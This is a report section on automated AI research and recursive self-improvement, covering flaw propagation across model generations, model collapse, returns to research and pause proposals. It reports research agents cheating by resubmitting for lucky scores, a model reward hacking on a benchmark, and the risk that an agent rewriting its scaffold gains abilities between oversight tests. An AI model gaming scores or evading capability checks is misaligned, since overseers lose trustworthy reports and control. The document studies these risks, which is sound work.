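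Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, combined over several benchmarks with a geometric mean. Uneven results lower this kind of average, so a method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another scores 30 percent, where an ordinary average would give 50. The best methods scored from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

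Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This does not show that the agents were better researchers, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The experiment closest to a seed improver used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. Sonnet chose its examples using the same kind of automated audit that produced its score, so the score may be somewhat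 inflated. Even so, a weaker model fixed many known flaws in a stronger one, which each model in a line of successors would have to do for the next.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, most of them attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same model. None of the cheats became a reported result. People may struggle to check such work. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and often left researchers with mistaken impressions.

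The agents could also measure their progress on each of the ten problems, which they could not do for an undiscovered flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating the harder parts of alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Much of the danger comes from shared errors, as with judges from the same model family. The paper points out that research agents share weights, training methods and data, so ten studies that agree may all contain the same mistake.

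Good traits may spread and persist too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some on subjects the training had not covered, and later harmful training eroded its good behaviour less. A successor trained further from those weights might therefore keep some of these traits.

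### Whether flaws grow or shrink over generations

A simple model shows how both outcomes are possible. Let *e* be the percentage of tests in which a model shows some flaw. Developers, including the model's predecessor, remove a share *c* of the flaw before the next generation, and new training adds *n* percentage points:

*e*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *c*)*e* + *n*

If *c* stays the same, the flaw settles at *n*/*c*, which is 2 percent when half of the flaw is removed and one percentage point is added each time. If the model doing the repairs completes only ten sixteenths of the work, as Astra did in the safety tasks, and removes proportionally less of the flaw each time, the flaw settles at 3.2 percent, which is worse but still stable.

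The flaw can grow out of control if it makes repairs less effective. Suppose *c* is 0.5 for a flawless model and falls by 0.05 for each percentage point of the flaw. With one point still added each generation, a line of models that starts at 6 percent will improve and settle at about 2.8 percent, but any line that starts above about 7.2 percent will get steadily worse. If training adds more than 1.25 points per generation, there is no stable level. These numbers are invented to illustrate why good results in one generation do not guarantee good results later.

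To measure these quantities, researchers could plant a known flaw in a model, let it help train its successor, and have each successor help train the next for several generations. A second line of models, in which people or an unrelated model did the same work, would show how much of the flaw came from the predecessor. None of the experiments described above followed a flaw past the first successor.

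Comparing a model with its immediate successor may reveal very little about whether a flaw is growing. Suppose a flaw appears in 5 percent of tests and that rate grows by a tenth each generation. The first successor would show the flaw in 5.5 percent of tests, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the change would require about 31,000 tests of each model. After ten generations the rate would be 13 percent, and about 200 tests of each model would be enough, but by then the flaw would have affected the training of nine more models.

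Lower scores for bad behaviour are encouraging, but the cause may remain. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent on a new benchmark of reward hacking, the lowest of any model tested. Training may have corrected the tendency to cheat, or the model may have learned that graders now punish cheating. Højmark and colleagues' method could help to tell which. If the model stayed honest even after being trained to believe that graders reward cheating, that would be better evidence of a correction than the low score. Repeating the test after more training would also be important, because each new generation would probably receive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues have not yet checked whether their repairs survive such training.

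## Whether the gains shrink or compound

A self-improvement loop accelerates only if its agents improve faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the model is frozen, there is a good argument that the gains must eventually fade. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true for a line of successor models.

### With a frozen model

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Bob Suh and Ryan Fortin prove a short result about any score with a fixed maximum. If the score cannot exceed 1 and every round of revision raises it, the gains can never add up to more than the room left at the start:

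gain 1 + gain 2 + gain 3 + … ≤ 1 − starting score

If the maximum score is 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 could gain 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, and so on forever. But it could gain a full 0.05 only eight times, so its gains have to shrink towards zero. The same is true on every benchmark scored in percent. This limit applies only to the score, so an agent near the top of an easy benchmark may still be getting much better at harder work. The result also doesn't show how soon the gains will fade.

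Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions about agents that rewrite themselves. The first is that a new scaffold can let the same model make changes it could not make before. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it previously could not check. The second is that the model's weights set a ceiling that no scaffold built by the model can exceed. If both are true, gains may fade and then pick up again when the agent finds a useful new tool, but they still end at the ceiling. Going higher requires new weights or a new architecture. Running more copies doesn't raise the ceiling, because choosing the best of several agents' answers only reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner.

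The second assumption fits most of the experiments in earlier sections, where using a different model often raised scores more than self-editing did. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. With a strong model, this worked better than fixed procedures, but with a medium one it worked worse. However, a frozen model that can write and run a training program could produce new weights, and the ceiling would not apply to the successor.

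The gains shrink over successive rounds in the paper's data, but the data don't show why. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its best score per task by an average of 0.097 in the second round, 0.036 in the third and 0.033 in the fourth. The stronger Claude Sonnet gained 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in the same rounds. Part of this decline is automatic, because tasks an agent has already solved add nothing to later averages and the unsolved ones are harder.

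The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes became smaller as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers who worked before AI tools existed. People also make large changes first and polish later, so the pattern isn't evidence of a limit to the model's ability. The agents in both datasets were working on other software, so neither measures how an agent does when it rewrites its own scaffold.

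A better test would hold the model fixed and give it increasingly powerful scaffolds, from one with no tools to one that lets the agent write and keep new tools. If the better scaffolds let the agent solve tasks that it could not solve before, however many times it tried, the first assumption would be right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe this experiment but have not run it.

The result would matter for oversight because companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new tests around training, for example after a training run ends or when the compute behind a model has grown a lot. The frameworks already call for testing models with good scaffolds, but an agent that rewrote its scaffold between tests could gain abilities without triggering a new one.

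### Training on a model's own output

Training successors can raise the limit on how capable the system becomes, and the easiest source of training data is the current model. But if each model learns only from text its predecessor wrote, quality can decline over the generations, which researchers call model collapse.

Chance alone can remove rare subjects from the training data. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about some rare subject, and each model trains on 10,000 documents written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the proportions it has seen, the next training set has a 37 percent chance of containing no document on that subject. Once the subject is gone, later models have nothing to learn it from. It has about an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations. Common subjects survive, so the text becomes more uniform. Real models also make mistakes, which their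 successors learn as if they were correct.

Keeping the old data prevents most of this. If each generation adds its documents to the collection instead of replacing it, the rare document stays, and each new batch makes up a smaller fraction of the collection, first a half, then a third, then a quarter. The variance that chance adds to a subject's share shrinks with the square of that fraction. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total variance stays below 1.65 times the first sample's variance. If each batch replaced the last, the total after ten generations would be about ten times the first sample's variance.

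An outside check on the data also helps. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that models have recently improved at mathematics and programming by making many attempts and learning from whether each one succeeds. A test or proof checker then supplies information that was not in the model's text. Checking doesn't preserve variety, since a rare subject can vanish even from a collection of correct answers. It also works less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. The alternative is more text written by people, which is running short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

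### How quickly one improvement could follow another

Economists have modeled what happens if training works and the successors take over the research. They usually measure progress by software efficiency, the capability that developers can get from a fixed amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-2 as an example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

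Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so the effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

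2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.7, the next two take 16 and 22 months. Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, would take just under three years if *r* is 2 and almost ten years if *r* is 0.7. Progress continues when *r* is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

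If *r* is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The number of AI systems doing research could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours, which suggests a workforce of about 20 million. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more compute than today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its compute to serve customers.

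### Estimates of the return on research

The table compares estimates of *r*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects them from *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and from papers by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column applies the formula above.

| Source | What it measures | *r* | Range | Third doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
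|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | 4 to 12 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9.5 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 16 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 6 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 9 months |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11 months |

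Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. Tadepalli's estimate shows how rough the method is. Language models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by as much as a factor of ten, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

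Staff numbers also leave out compute, which grew at the same time. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make *r* look too high. For example, if salaries are a third of research spending and compute is the rest, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's supply of AI chips does, then averaging the growth of the two inputs, weighted by spending, as Cunningham and colleagues recommend, lowers *r* from 1.07 to about 0.85. A loop that added AI researchers but no chips would do even worse.

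The estimates may also be too low. Most cover only pre-training and ignore progress in post-training and scaffolds. They may also undervalue intelligence. They count researchers as if enough mediocre ones could match a brilliant one, but mediocre researchers might never find certain ideas, however many of them there are.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assumes that no other bottleneck appears and that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli assume that doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the speed, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. With that limit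 and the same *r*, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months, so this assumption matters less than whether *r* is above 1.

### The work that AI cannot speed up

The formula assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, Amdahl's law limits research just as it limits code review. Speeding up 90 percent of the work 50-fold speeds up the whole by a factor of

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/50) ≈ 8.5

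Making the AI's share 500 times as fast instead would raise this only to 9.8. Automating another 5 percent of the work, still at 50 times the speed, would raise it to 14.5. Past a certain point, the share of work that AI can do matters more than its speed.

Amdahl's law assumes that every kind of work remains equally necessary, but a laboratory might rely more on the kinds that have become cheap. It could, for example, run a hundred quick experiments instead of having a person think carefully about which one to run. Tadepalli's model allows for such substitution. If AI can do a share α of the work and compute is unlimited, total research can grow by at most a factor of

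(1/(1 − α))<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is 0, no replacement is possible, and automating 90 percent of the work allows a tenfold increase, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. That value comes from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured it well for AI research.

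In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency grows fast enough to keep expanding the AI workforce and the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough that they don't hold the acceleration back. Neither can make up for the other. For example, if AI can do more kinds of tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread over more work.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, and the lengths of the tasks behind them, to estimate how quickly the human share shrinks. Every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work, and the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Although only about half of that growth came from better software, the return for this requirement is still 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research and Tadepalli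 assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both requirements held in 49 percent, and only the efficiency requirement failed in another 37 percent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as a probability, because the ranges come from sparse historical data. The simulations are more useful for identifying what to measure. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other quantities together.

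Some parts of the software can also limit the gains from improving others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that runs at half its possible speed, which an AI can at most double, no matter how capable it is. They expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to test and further gains then depend on slower progress elsewhere.

### Whether better ideas can replace compute

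Developing a new training method usually requires experiments, which need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and shared the same chips, each would have one ten-thousandth of the compute for experiments that each person has now.

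Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their main model, the two were good substitutes, so a growing number of AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed supply of chips. In a second model, they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and found that labour could hardly replace compute, so more researchers would bring little extra progress without more chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

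More efficient software does not remove the second kind of bottleneck. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the compute of a full training run. When a company doubles its efficiency, it will typically use the same amount of compute to train a better model, and each experiment for that model will still need 1 percent of that amount. The company can therefore run no more experiments than before.

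Whether the gains shrink or compound depends largely on how far results from small models apply to large ones. In autoresearch, changes that an agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on one with 24 layers. Researchers can also predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones. But some methods show their full value only at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little. An AI that tested only small models might have passed over it.

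Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, think AI researchers might find ways around a shortage of compute. They might get better at predicting large-scale results, design experiments that use less compute, or favor methods that need fewer experiments. This is plausible, but there is little evidence so far on how much compute these changes would save.

Better models also bring in more revenue, which a company can spend on more chips to build even better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any contribution from AI researchers. It is slower than a loop in software because factories, power supplies and data centres take time to build.

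### The time each generation takes

The growth formula treats progress as continuous, but successors arrive one at a time. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it limits how explosive the process can be.

Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings would then take 45 months, after which speed would double every three months. That is extremely fast, at 16-fold a year, but it is steady exponential growth.

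Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains in ability must add up without limit. Generations that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, but generations that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. Ord considers a true singularity unlikely because each generation will almost certainly take some minimum time.

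Growth that never becomes infinite is still not very reassuring, because the gains per generation can grow. Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current ability. A system that starts at 2 reaches 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and more than 3 million after four. Ord regards this type of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, as the usual outcome if improvements keep compounding.

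Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation required a run of this length, it would take at least that long. A loop could avoid most of this delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by shortening the runs, but nobody knows how much either would help. New scaffolds take only hours or days to produce, but if the model is frozen, their gains are limited by the ceiling discussed above.

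### Present strength and forecasts

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, measuring models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9 percent. Compounded over ten points, that rate would make research 2.4 times as productive, while self-sustaining progress would require research to become four times as productive.

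The figure has been rising. It depends partly on employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and earlier polls suggest that such reports are unreliable. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed does not contradict the estimate. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if staff and compute stopped growing, and AI companies have kept adding both.

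In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team wrote that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fade, but that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration might also remain narrow if models quickly became better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improved less at the work that most of the economy needs.

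Forecasts of when AI will take over the work moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of the year, the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if METR's trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person several months.

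These dates are not forecasts of when progress would become self-sustaining. People might still choose the experiments after coding was automated, and even full automation would not be enough if *r* were below 1 or experiments needed more chips than the company had.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more data and compute, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people continue to set the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and compute determines the pace. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely, because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off, and considers the second the most likely path at present. It adds that even the third would not speed up everything else, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients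 for ten years.

### Proposals to slow or pause

If progress accelerated within months, governments and companies would have little time to respond after noticing it. Ord lists several restrictions they could adopt in advance, including a limit on how much capabilities may increase per month and a compulsory pause when a model reaches certain capability levels. Both depend on a good measure of capability, which researchers still lack.

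Anthropic wants it to be possible to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. It expects it would take part if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify that they had. A pause would have to include several well-funded companies in more than one country, and they would need to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argues that a company that stopped alone would mostly give up its place to a competitor.

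Verification is the hardest part. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can check on each other, but says such systems took decades to build. Its promise to slow down therefore depends on a verification system that does not exist yet, although it says it will help develop one.

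Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, propose measures that governments could begin before reaching an international agreement. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much the same information, because outsiders cannot estimate the strength of the loop without it. Independent auditors could test models before companies use them internally, and some might work inside the companies. Governments could also require safety measures before a company expands its automated research, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs in a data center. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favorite.

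A rule that covered only new chips or very large training runs would miss much of what this section describes. A software loop could speed up on chips that a company already owns, through many small experiments and changes to scaffolds. Inspectors would need to know how the company was using those chips to notice it.
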